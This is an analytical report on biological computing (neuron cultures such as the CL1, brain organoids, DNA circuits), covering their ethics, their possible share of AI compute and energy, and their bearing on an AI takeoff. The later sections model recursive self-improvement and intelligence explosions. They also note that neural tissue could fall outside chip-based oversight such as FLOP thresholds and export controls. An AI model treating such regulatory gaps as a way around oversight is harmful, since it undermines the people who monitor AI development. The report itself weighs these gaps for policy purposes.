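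Academics have proposed firmer limits, such as bringing organoids under the laws that protect research animals or regulating them by the stage of fetal development they resemble. The Nuffield Council considers new legislation "premature" and recommends shared guidance, with markers of possible sentience that would trigger closer scrutiny. The Asilomar report proposes drafting international guidelines over two to three years, which would take until at least 2028. No government is known to have adopted the proposed moratorium or any other cap.

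### How far this could limit supply

Consent is unlikely to limit the number of neurons. Stem cells multiply indefinitely, so a few donors who explicitly agree to their cells being used for computing could supply the whole industry, even if most people refuse. Once a company had cell lines from these donors, it could grow replacement cultures in about 90 days. But relying on a few donors is risky, because a successful challenge to one person's consent could affect thousands of machines.

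Moral status could be a much tighter limit, but only if the technology succeeds. UK law allows experiments on protected animals only under licence and requires researchers to replace animals where possible. If the same law covered sentient tissue, silicon chips would be an obvious replacement wherever they could do the same job. A licence might be easy to justify for studying Alzheimer's disease but not for answering customer emails. Companies could move to countries with weaker rules, although the Nuffield Council wants UK tissue banks to refuse overseas requests that do not meet UK standards. For now, problems with oxygen supply, electrodes and training limit neuron computers far more than ethics does.

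Using animal cells would avoid the problem of human donors and, judging by the Pong results, they would perform almost as well. But if a large piece of human tissue could suffer, so could a similar piece of mouse tissue. Human organoids also involve animal use, since researchers often grow them in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumours. One mouse provides enough for 64 to 192 organoids, so the 38,000 organoids needed to hold a brain's worth of neurons would take about 200 to 600 mice.

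Using deliberately simple tissue is a better solution. A flat culture with no distinct brain regions gives little reason to suspect that it feels anything, and a company could run many of them separately. But it would give up the larger, more organised tissue needed for any hope of competing with silicon. The company might try to recover some of the lost computing ability by linking simple cultures electronically, as Cortical Labs has done with HIVE. HIVE's 15 units contain about 3 million neurons, more than a bee's brain, and nobody has settled whether a regulator should count them as one system or 15.

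## Whether biological computing could add to AI's compute and energy supply

A new kind of hardware matters to AI's computing supply only once it provides a noticeable share, and the supply from silicon is already large and growing fast. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of over 15 million H100-equivalents and drew more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 140 neuron computers in Melbourne and Singapore together draw about 3.5 kilowatts, based on Cortical Labs' figure of 25 watts per unit.

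### The supply a newcomer has to match

Estimates of the world's total AI computing capacity vary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Google has around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) gives figures for July 2026 that imply about 44 million. This estimate is probably too high, because the figures seem to include sites still under construction.

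Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales and found that capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. It estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The figures differ mainly because the longer period includes 2023, when additions grew about sixfold. Epoch AI also estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. If the stock was 15 to 20 million at the end of that year, and 2026 added 2.5 times as much as 2025 did, it would now be around 40 to 50 million.

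Even these figures may understate the growth in useful capacity. An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic capacity, while much of the recent progress has been in memory and in the links between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that chips are also becoming roughly 40% more efficient each year, although the same page gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29% a year. By the synaptic comparison made earlier, a brain is 5 to 50 times as efficient as an H100 in a data centre. The H100 came out in 2022, so an improvement of 40% a year would make chips as efficient as the brain between 2027 and 2034.

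That may be too optimistic, because part of the past improvement came from using shorter numbers, and Epoch AI thinks chip designers have already made most of the easy gains there. Progress in 8-bit arithmetic alone has been slower. Google's TPUv7, which began shipping in 2025, has 2.3 times the capacity of an H100 and a rated power of 960 watts, so it does 1.7 times as much per watt. That is an improvement of only about 19% a year, and at that pace silicon would match the brain's efficiency between 2031 and 2044.

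Either way, wetware has to compete with the chips on sale when it is ready. If that takes ten more years, those chips will be 6 times as efficient as today's at the slower rate and 29 times as efficient at the faster one.

### What limits the supply of AI computing

In its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres will double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or some 43 gigawatts. The IEA expects grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back growth. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) instead extends the current trend and finds that AI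 data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade.

Packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, was the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the shortage then moved to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it and have effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Memory now makes up about two thirds of an AI chip's component costs. Advanced processor wafers have been easier to get, because AI uses only about 11% of them and AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for more.

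Wetware would avoid most of this supply chain. A culture needs an electrode array, which is much simpler to make than an AI chip, and it needs no high-bandwidth memory because its synapses both store and apply the weights. A shortage that lasts for years makes this advantage more valuable.

The amounts are very small, however. If each of the 200,000 neurons in a CL1 had as many synapses as a neuron in a brain, together they would store about 170 megabytes. NVIDIA's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory and costs about $43,000. Matching that memory would take about 1,700 CL1s, costing $34 million to $59 million, and nobody could write a chosen model into them.

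DNA can store far more, but it is much too slow to relieve a shortage of fast memory. A DNA archive would compete with tape and hard disks.

Efficient hardware could do more to ease the limit on grid connections than any other limit on AI's compute and energy supply. But no one has yet shown that a neuron computer saves energy, and generating electricity from living cells would take far too much land to replace a grid connection.

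Data centre operators also have quicker remedies. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. If US data centres could partly shut down at times of peak demand, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the existing grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. This is technically difficult because training runs need steady power, but it is a much smaller change than replacing the chips.

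### How many doublings to reach 1 per cent

Suppose biological computers had to draw 1% of the 10 gigawatts that AI chips drew in January 2026. That is 100 megawatts, less than xAI added in those 122 days. Starting from 3.5 kilowatts, the number of doublings is:

n = log<sub>2</sub>(100,000,000 / 3,500) = 14.8

If AI stopped growing, the CL1s' combined power use would have to double about 15 times to reach 1% of AI's 10 gigawatts. The 10 gigawatts covers only the chips, while a CL1's power includes its life support and computer. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts with cooling, networking and other equipment included, and reaching 1% of that would take 16.4 doublings.

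A supply of 100 megawatts would run 4 million CL1s at 25 watts each. Together they would contain about as many neurons as nine human brains. They would cost $80 billion even at the price Cortical Labs charges for units bought in racks. That is more than the $52 billion that the four leading US chip designers spent on all their chip components in 2025. If the cultures lasted six months, the owners would need 8 million new ones a year.

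AI's power use will not stand still in the meantime. If biological computing doubles every B years and AI's power use doubles every A years, the time needed to reach 1% is:

t = 14.8 / (1/B − 1/A)

Ostrovsky reports that the power requirements of data centres have been doubling roughly every year, so A is about 1.

| Doubling time of biological computing | Years to 1% if AI's power use stays fixed | Years to 1% if AI's power use doubles every year | Doublings needed in the second case |
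|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.7 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 6 months | 7.4 | 15 | 30 |
| 9 months | 11 | 44 | 59 |
| 12 months | 15 | Never | n/a |

AI's power use cannot keep doubling for decades. After 11 more years it would exceed the roughly 20 terawatts that humanity now uses for everything. The true figures therefore lie between the two cases. To reach even the fixed target by the end of 2035, biological computing would have to double about every seven months for nine years. AI computing has grown that fast since 2022, but its growth came from sales of chips that already did valuable work.

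We have little evidence of how fast the number of neuron computers is growing. The two sites had 120 units in March 2026 and 140 in August. At that rate, the number would double in nearly two years, but five months is too short to establish a trend, and the count excludes units sold to laboratories. If the Singapore site grows to the 1,000 units its partners have discussed, the total will be eight times today's, which is three of the 15 doublings.

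### Why power is a poor stand-in for computing

Power use is a poor measure of how much computing wetware contributes, because it rises with inefficiency. A CL1 with a less efficient pump would draw more power and bring the total closer to 1% of AI's power without computing anything extra. If wetware became as efficient as its supporters hope, it could supply 1% of AI's computing with much less than 1% of AI's power.

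Counting operations avoids this problem but requires an assumption about how many chip operations equal one synaptic operation. By the earlier estimate, a CL1 performs about 200 million synaptic operations per second. If each counts as one multiplication, all 140 units together provide about 1/36,000 of the compute of one H100. Reaching one per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents, or 150,000, would take 32 doublings.

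The number of FLOP a synaptic event is worth is uncertain. Carlsmith's estimates allow for around a hundred, but even a thousand multiplications per event would remove only ten of the 32 doublings. A DNA network would need many more doublings. By the earlier estimate, matching a single H100 would take 7×10<sup>17</sup> tubes of the nine-digit network, which is 59 doublings from one tube.

These counts also assume that every synaptic operation does useful work, which no experiment has shown. The best measure would be how much of the same valuable task each machine completes, but neuron computers and AI chips have no such task in common yet.

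### How demand could absorb an efficiency gain

More efficient hardware does not necessarily reduce energy use. The economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption by making steam power worth using for more things. AI has followed the same pattern so far. Chips do more per watt each year, yet Epoch AI's *AI energy use* concludes that demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency. Ostrovsky adds that developers have used the savings to build larger models, which attract more customers.

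If a grid connection limits a data centre's output, the owner will use any energy saving to do more computing, and total electricity use will stay the same. If scarce hardware is the limit instead, the saving does lower electricity use.

Lower electricity bills alone would not increase demand much, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Running an H100 for four years, including its share of the data centre's overhead, takes about 49 megawatt-hours, which costs $4,900 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip itself costs about $25,000. Free electricity would therefore cut the combined cost by about a sixth, and by less once servers and buildings are included. A biological computer would have to be cheap to buy as well as to run.

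For now, customers seem ready to use any new capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips can produce grows 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, demand would use up a one-time tenfold efficiency gain in about two years. Epoch AI stresses that the demand figures are very uncertain, partly because they combine tokens from models of different sizes, and tenfold growth cannot last long.

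This weakens the argument, common in coverage of biocomputing, that living neurons would shrink AI's environmental footprint. They might do so if governments also capped or taxed data centres' electricity use, or if demand levelled off. Even if they didn't, greater efficiency would still be useful, because society would get more computing for the same energy.

### Neuromorphic, in-memory and optical chips

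Several kinds of unconventional chip aim for the same savings as wetware, and they contain nothing that has to be fed. The neuromorphic chips described earlier save energy by staying idle until a signal arrives. In-memory chips deal with the larger expense of moving weights between memory and processor. In the analog version, a grid of wires has an adjustable resistor at each crossing, and how easily each resistor conducts represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows, and the current flowing out of column j is:

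I<sub>j</sub> = G<sub>1j</sub>V<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>2j</sub>V<sub>2</sub> + … + G<sub>nj</sub>V<sub>n</sub>

In a grid of resistors, the current from column j is the sum of V<sub>i</sub>G<sub>ij</sub> over all rows, where V<sub>i</sub> is the voltage on row i and G<sub>ij</sub> is the conductance where that row meets the column. This is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs, and the grid computes it in one step without moving any weights. But the resistors are imprecise, and converting voltages and currents to and from digital numbers can use up much of the energy saved. Olin-Ammentorp lists combining dense memory with computing and reducing these conversions among the most promising directions for brain-inspired hardware.

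Optical chips represent numbers by the strength or timing of light waves, which add when beams combine. Light can carry many signals through one channel at once and loses little energy on the way. But optical parts are much larger than transistors, and the chips usually still have to load a model's weights from electronic memory.

| Hardware | Source of the hoped-for saving | Where manufacturers can make it | Can it load a trained model? |
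|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic chips | Circuits idle until a signal arrives | Existing chip factories | Yes, often after conversion |
| In-memory chips | Weights stay where the multiplication happens | Existing chip factories, some with added materials | Yes, with small errors in analog versions |
| Optical chips | Light carries and combines the signals | Existing factories with optical processes | Yes |
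| Neural cultures | Synapses store and apply weights | Cell-culture laboratories | No |
| DNA circuits | Each reaction needs very little energy | DNA synthesis plants | Only tiny ones, by mixing strands in set amounts |

Because these chips use existing factories, they may compete with ordinary AI chips for wafers and packaging. But many of them can be made on older production lines, and an in-memory chip that held a whole model would not need the scarce fast memory. Unlike neural tissue, these chips also allow a trained model to be copied.

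Even with these advantages, unconventional chips have made little headway in large-scale AI. The five designers that Epoch AI tracks sell conventional digital accelerators and account for the large majority of AI computing capacity. Customers have software written for those accelerators, and the accelerators improve every year, so a newcomer needs a large advantage to persuade them to switch. Wetware faces the same difficulty, and it is less mature and cannot run existing software. An investor who only wanted to reduce AI's energy use would have good reason to fund in-memory chips first.

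### What advocates expect

Most of the people closest to the research do not predict that wetware will supply much of AI's computing soon. When Johns Hopkins University announced its organoid intelligence programme in 2023, Thomas Hartung said it would take decades to build something comparable to any type of computer. Cortical Labs presents the CL1 as a complement to silicon. The arithmetic above is consistent with these views, but not with the suggestion in some publicity about living data centres that the technology could ease AI's energy shortage this decade.

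The advocates' best argument is that early growth rates are a poor guide to a technology's future when its main use is still unknown. Graphics chips were sold for video games until researchers found that they trained neural networks well. If neuroscientists learned how to make cultures retain skills, demand could rise quickly, and stem cells multiply without a chip factory. But graphics chips were already fast, cheap and programmable when AI researchers adopted them, and a CL1 is none of these.

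Robotics is the niche that best fits the brain's ability to respond quickly without batching and to keep learning. Olin-Ammentorp compares today's AI to large aircraft, which never replaced carrier pigeons for delivering small packages, though drones later did. Wetware might likewise fill a gap left by silicon, but it would have to improve a great deal first, since the cultures in the navigation study took 6 to 12 seconds per move. It would also remain a small part of the computing supply. Reaching 1% of AI's power use this way would take 4 million robots with a CL1 each, nearly as many as the industrial robots now in operation.

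Drug testing is a more secure market, because its customers want to study the living tissue itself. A company could sell them thousands of units without adding to the supply of AI computing. The sales would still help indirectly by paying for better pumps, denser electrodes and more uniform cultures. Research on the tissue might also reveal how neurons learn from so few examples, but engineers would probably apply that discovery to silicon first.

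A higher estimate would need evidence that the tissue can do valuable work and that more tissue does more of it. The most useful early result would be a neuron computer that used less energy per correct answer than the best silicon system, counting the whole machine, on a task too complex for a lookup table. It would also have to retain the skill for weeks. After that, scaling would matter most. Power per neuron has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, or four to five tenfold steps. A company that achieved two of these steps in a row, with better performance each time, would be a much more credible supplier of computing. A way to grow cultures that already have a chosen skill would change the outlook more than either result, because each unit would no longer need separate training.

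Sales could also provide evidence, if customers began renting neuron computers for ordinary computing rather than to study neurons. For DNA, the evidence would be synthesis becoming cheap enough to make archives affordable, which would add to the supply of storage but not of computing.

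## Whether biological computing could change the speed of an AI takeoff

Hardware that supplies less than 1% of AI's computing power would hardly affect a takeoff directly. It could matter more if it multiplied much faster than chips do, or became available just when chips ran short. A simple model of how AI speeds up its own development helps show when either could happen.

### A simple feedback model

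Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe takeoff as a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level, so halving the computing doubles the efficiency. Research effort comes from people, from AI systems running on chips, and from chips used for experiments. The computing used to train each new model enters separately. The loop keeps accelerating by itself if:

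a × b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% rise in research effort, b is the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable, and c is the percentage rise in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If the product of a, b and c is above 1, progress speeds up even with a fixed number of people and chips, and if it is below 1, progress slows unless people or chips keep increasing.

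Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with an index from Epoch AI and found that each one-point gain on it would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to pass this test. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

Progress has already sped up, however. METR, which tests AI models' abilities, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration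 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This acceleration is compatible with a product below 1, because the supply of chips is still growing.

### Where new hardware would enter

A new substrate would add to the computing available for research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as an average of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending:

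g = s<sub>L</sub>g<sub>L</sub> + s<sub>E</sub>g<sub>E</sub> + s<sub>K</sub>g<sub>K</sub>

Each s is a share of spending and each g is a growth rate, for human labour (L), computing for experiments (E) and computing that runs AI researchers (K). If computing accounts for two thirds of spending, 1% more computing raises research effort by about 0.7%. At the growth rate since 2022, the world's AI computing capacity grows by 1% every three days, so wetware that added 1% would bring progress forward by about three days. Wetware that matched the capacity of all the world's AI chips would bring it forward by only seven months, unless wetware then kept growing faster than chips.

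Extra computing is worth more if it is the input holding research back. Suppose research effort, R, depends on labour and experiments like this:

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E)

L now includes AI researchers as well as people, and both inputs, labour and computing for experiments, start at 1. Even with unlimited labour, R rises only to 2, and raising it further requires more computing for experiments. If labour could easily replace experiments, R would have no such ceiling.

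Nobody knows which description is closer to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two models to data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing could replace each other in one model, but both were necessary in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier AI models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs, but that the data cannot settle whether they have to.

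A shortage of computing for experiments would not necessarily help wetware, though. Most of these experiments test changes to artificial networks, which a neural culture cannot run. Cultures also cannot pool what they learn in a large training run. Tissue could still take over the work of AI researchers, but only if it learned to do research.

More hardware also doesn't help with tasks that only people can do. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI technology has two separate effects. It gets more research out of each unit of computing, and it reduces the share of tasks that need a person. A new substrate would produce only something like the first effect. If the remaining human tasks are essential, adding machines for the other tasks soon achieves little.

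### Ninety days to grow a culture

METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, the length would increase by more than three quarters in the 90 days needed to grow one culture of human neurons.

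Improving wetware will probably take many rounds of growing tissue, testing it and changing the method. Ten rounds with 90 days of growth each would take two and a half years, even if the tests and decisions took no time. If METR's trend continued that long, AI could by then complete tasks that take a person about four working years.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that is only about four months of progress. A more serious reservation is that the tasks mostly test programming skill, which does not make cells grow.

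A culture takes 90 days to be ready to start learning. A large AI training run can also take three months or more, but it produces a skilled model that the developer can copy and keep improving.

A takeoff driven by software could be over before wetware mattered. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that, once AI research is fully automated, a 1% increase in research effort would raise software efficiency by 1.2% to 1.9%. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. If these returns held and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. In that time, a lab could grow only six cultures one after another, and wetware must cut its power per neuron by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to compete with today's chips.

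Other forecasts vary widely. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Tom Davidson's March 2025 estimate that a takeoff would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and possibly ten years into one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that simply extrapolating the acceleration at Anthropic gives superintelligence within a year. That assumes the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might prevent compounding. If those bottlenecks are severe, a takeoff could last decades, and new hardware would have time to develop.

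### How far AI could speed up biology

Supporters of wetware can reply that a takeoff would speed up biology too. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of millions of them. Some of that labour could go into neuroscience, where AI could run automated laboratories day and night, design proteins that make neurons mature faster, and test thousands of tissue designs in parallel. It might also work out from existing data how a brain determines which synapses to change. The field's progress over the past twenty years, when a few small groups worked largely by hand, would then be a poor guide to its future pace.

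This is a good argument, because much of the delay in wetware research isn't caused by the cells. Zhou and colleagues searched for stimulation settings for more than 4,000 hours of running time, or about six days for each of their 26 cultures. Split across 1,296 cultures in parallel, the same search would have taken about three hours. It was already automated, and a better simulation of the tissue could reduce the number of trials needed.

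| Step | Time now | How far AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning experiments and analysing results | Days to months | Almost entirely |
| Searching for stimulation settings | Over 4,000 hours of running time | To hours, with enough cultures in parallel |
| Turning stem cells into young neurons | 30 to 40 days | Laboratories can avoid the wait by keeping frozen stock |
| Maturing on the chip | 60 days | Perhaps to two or three weeks, with different cells or genetic changes |
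| Learning a task | 6 to 12 seconds per move | Partly, but synapses need time to change |
| Checking that a skill lasts six months | Six months | Only if an early sign reliably predicts the result |

The steps that depend on cell growth limit the total gain. If a round of research takes W days of work that AI can speed up by a factor s, and G days of growth that it cannot, then:

time per round = W/s + G

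With 90 days of each, even infinitely fast AI would only halve the time, from 180 days to 90. Shortening the growth period matters more. The fastest-developing human neurons mentioned earlier become active within 14 days. If cells like these were good enough, a round could take two weeks, about a thirteenth of the original 180 days. But active neurons are not necessarily mature, and larger tissue with several connected regions would probably take much longer to develop.

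Chan and colleagues expect biology research to depend more than AI research on slow, noisy or expensive real-world feedback. AI that sped up work on biological computing would also be improving silicon. Engineers can simulate a new circuit quite accurately before making it, but nobody can yet simulate how neural tissue will grow and learn. Faster research therefore does not favour biological computing over silicon unless chips run out of room for improvement first.

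### Growing cells is easier than growing computers

The strongest reason to think biological computing could change the speed of a takeoff is that cells copy themselves. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes, and human stem cells double in about a day. The synaptic comparison used earlier implies that matching one H100 takes about 10<sup>12</sup> neurons, so matching the stock of AI chips in January 2026 would take about 1.5×10<sup>19</sup> neurons. A population that started from one stem cell and doubled every day would reach that number of cells in 64 days.

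The raw materials would not be an obstacle. The cells would weigh about 235,000 tonnes if they were packed as densely as in a brain. If they also used energy at the rate a brain does, they would consume 7 million tonnes of sugar a year, or about 4% of world production, although real culture medium also contains much more expensive ingredients.

But the rest of the machine does not copy itself. At 200,000 neurons per unit, these cells would need 75 trillion electrode arrays, each with its own pumps and electronics. Neurons also stop dividing once they form, so a trained culture cannot multiply and pass on what it has learned. The supply of working computers can grow only as fast as the supply of whichever part is slowest to produce, and the electrode arrays have to be made in factories.

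A fruit fly comes closer to a self-copying computer, though nobody can program it. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, not far short of a CL1, and its genome also produces the wiring, the senses and a set of instincts. Forethought, the institute where Davidson works, uses fast-breeding organisms like the fruit fly as a reference point in its 2025 work on an "industrial explosion", in which robots build the factories that make more robots.

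Self-copying industry does not need biology either. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it used robots for all work and reinvested everything it made. With 2017 production methods, output would double in about a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included.

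Robots and computer chips make up such a small part of this economy that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow its growth. Much cheaper computers, whether silicon or biological, would therefore not speed it up much. Electricity would be a tighter constraint at first. Binder estimates that the electricity supply would take about four years to double from today's level, and another two to double again. Hardware that needed much less energy would be most useful in those years, but it would have to be ready when they began.

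Fast-growing cells might contribute more by making materials than by computing. A vat of engineered microbes that produces plastics or chemicals does not need training or an electrode for every few thousand cells.

### When heat becomes the limit

If an economy keeps doubling, its waste heat eventually becomes hard to get rid of. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts. Six doublings would raise that to nearly 1,300 terawatts, or 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If the energy came from nuclear power or fossil fuels, the heat alone would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Solar power would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

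Once total power is capped, the amount of computing depends on energy efficiency. A brain uses 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the Landauer limit for each synaptic operation, while an H100 in a data centre uses about 5×10<sup>8</sup> times the limit for each multiplication. Both are so far from the limit that the brain's present lead is little evidence of which material would eventually be more efficient. The hundredfold improvement that Davidson and colleagues still expect from current chip technology would make chips 2 to 20 times as efficient as a brain.

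Engineers could go further with reversible computing. A circuit that erases nothing, and so keeps enough information to run backwards, can in principle avoid the Landauer limit and recover most of the energy in its signals. In many such designs, the energy lost per operation falls in proportion to the time, t, that the operation takes. If a computer has to perform Q operations per second, and k is a constant that depends on the device, then:

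power = Qk/t

number of devices = Qt

Running devices ten times more slowly cuts the power needed for the same total output to a tenth, but it requires ten times as many devices. That would be worthwhile if factories were plentiful and heat were the main constraint. Nobody has built a large computer that works this way, so the saving remains theoretical.

Neural tissue already computes with many slow parts, but it cannot recover the energy it uses. Each pulse lets ions flow across the cell's membrane, and the cell must use more fuel to pump them back. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature. Machines in deep space could take advantage of this, but human neurons need to stay near 37°C.

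If any biological computer is competitive at that stage, it will more likely compute with molecules than with neurons. By Adleman's estimate, the energy used to join two DNA strands is far closer to the thermodynamic minimum than the energy used by a synapse. Making and resetting the strands wastes much more energy, but engineers might design molecules that avoid those losses. Such a machine would be efficient because its parts are small, and it would not have to resemble a brain.

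### Rules written for chips

Governments can slow or monitor a takeoff through the supply of chips, because a few companies make the most advanced ones, officials can count them, and their speed has a standard measure. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Export controls have restricted chips above a certain performance. Neither kind of rule fits a neural culture, which performs no floating-point operations and comes from cells that many laboratories can grow.

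Nobody could currently use this gap to escape the rules. About 600 H100s running at full speed could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Matching them with CL1s would take about 3 billion units drawing over 70 gigawatts. Even if each synaptic event counts as 100 FLOP, it would take 58 million units costing more than $1 trillion, so smuggling 600 H100s would be a far easier way to avoid attention.

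The gap would matter if tissue approached a brain's efficiency. The same capacity would then need about 6×10<sup>14</sup> neurons, which would weigh 9 tonnes and draw about 135 kilowatts, a sixth of what the chips and their data centre would need. The tissue could fit in an ordinary building and would be hard to detect from its electricity use. But it would contain 20 million times as many neurons as the Melbourne and Singapore sites combined, so regulators would have plenty of warning unless growth became extremely fast. The owner would also need a way to train all the tissue as one system.

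Regulators could prepare by basing some rules on what a system can do rather than what it is made of. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research AI carries out and how fast their models are improving. Those reports would cover AI systems running on neurons as well as those running on chips. Sellers of neuron computers could also report large orders, which would be little work for them while the market is small.

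### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, biological computing stays marginal. This happens if advances in software or conventional hardware complete the takeoff before biological computing is ready, or if AI progress is slow but nobody finds a way to keep tissue trained, copy its skills and reduce the equipment it needs. Since either condition is enough, this is the most likely outcome.

In the second scenario, biological computing finds a niche. Neuron cultures would have to keep a skill for weeks and do some job better than a cheap chip, perhaps in robots that learn as they work. Even if they couldn't, drug testing could support an industry. The direct effect on takeoff would still be tiny, but research on the cultures could have a far larger one if it revealed a better way for AI to learn. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed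 for a given level of AI by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a discovery that made training 10% more efficient would be worth about a month of progress, and a tenfold gain about two years.

In the third, biological computing becomes significant late in a takeoff. This would require at least five things:

- Software improvements slow down while more computing is still valuable.
- Chips or electricity stay scarce, and silicon does not reach the brain's efficiency first.
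- AI finds a way to grow large, well-supplied tissue quickly.
- Someone learns to give new tissue a chosen skill without training each piece separately.
- Governments allow it, despite the greater chance that such tissue can feel.

If five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, all five would be met about 3% of the time. These conditions are linked, however. AI that could design large tissue might also work out how to program it, which makes meeting all five more likely. But AI that good at engineering would probably also improve silicon, which makes the second condition harder to meet.
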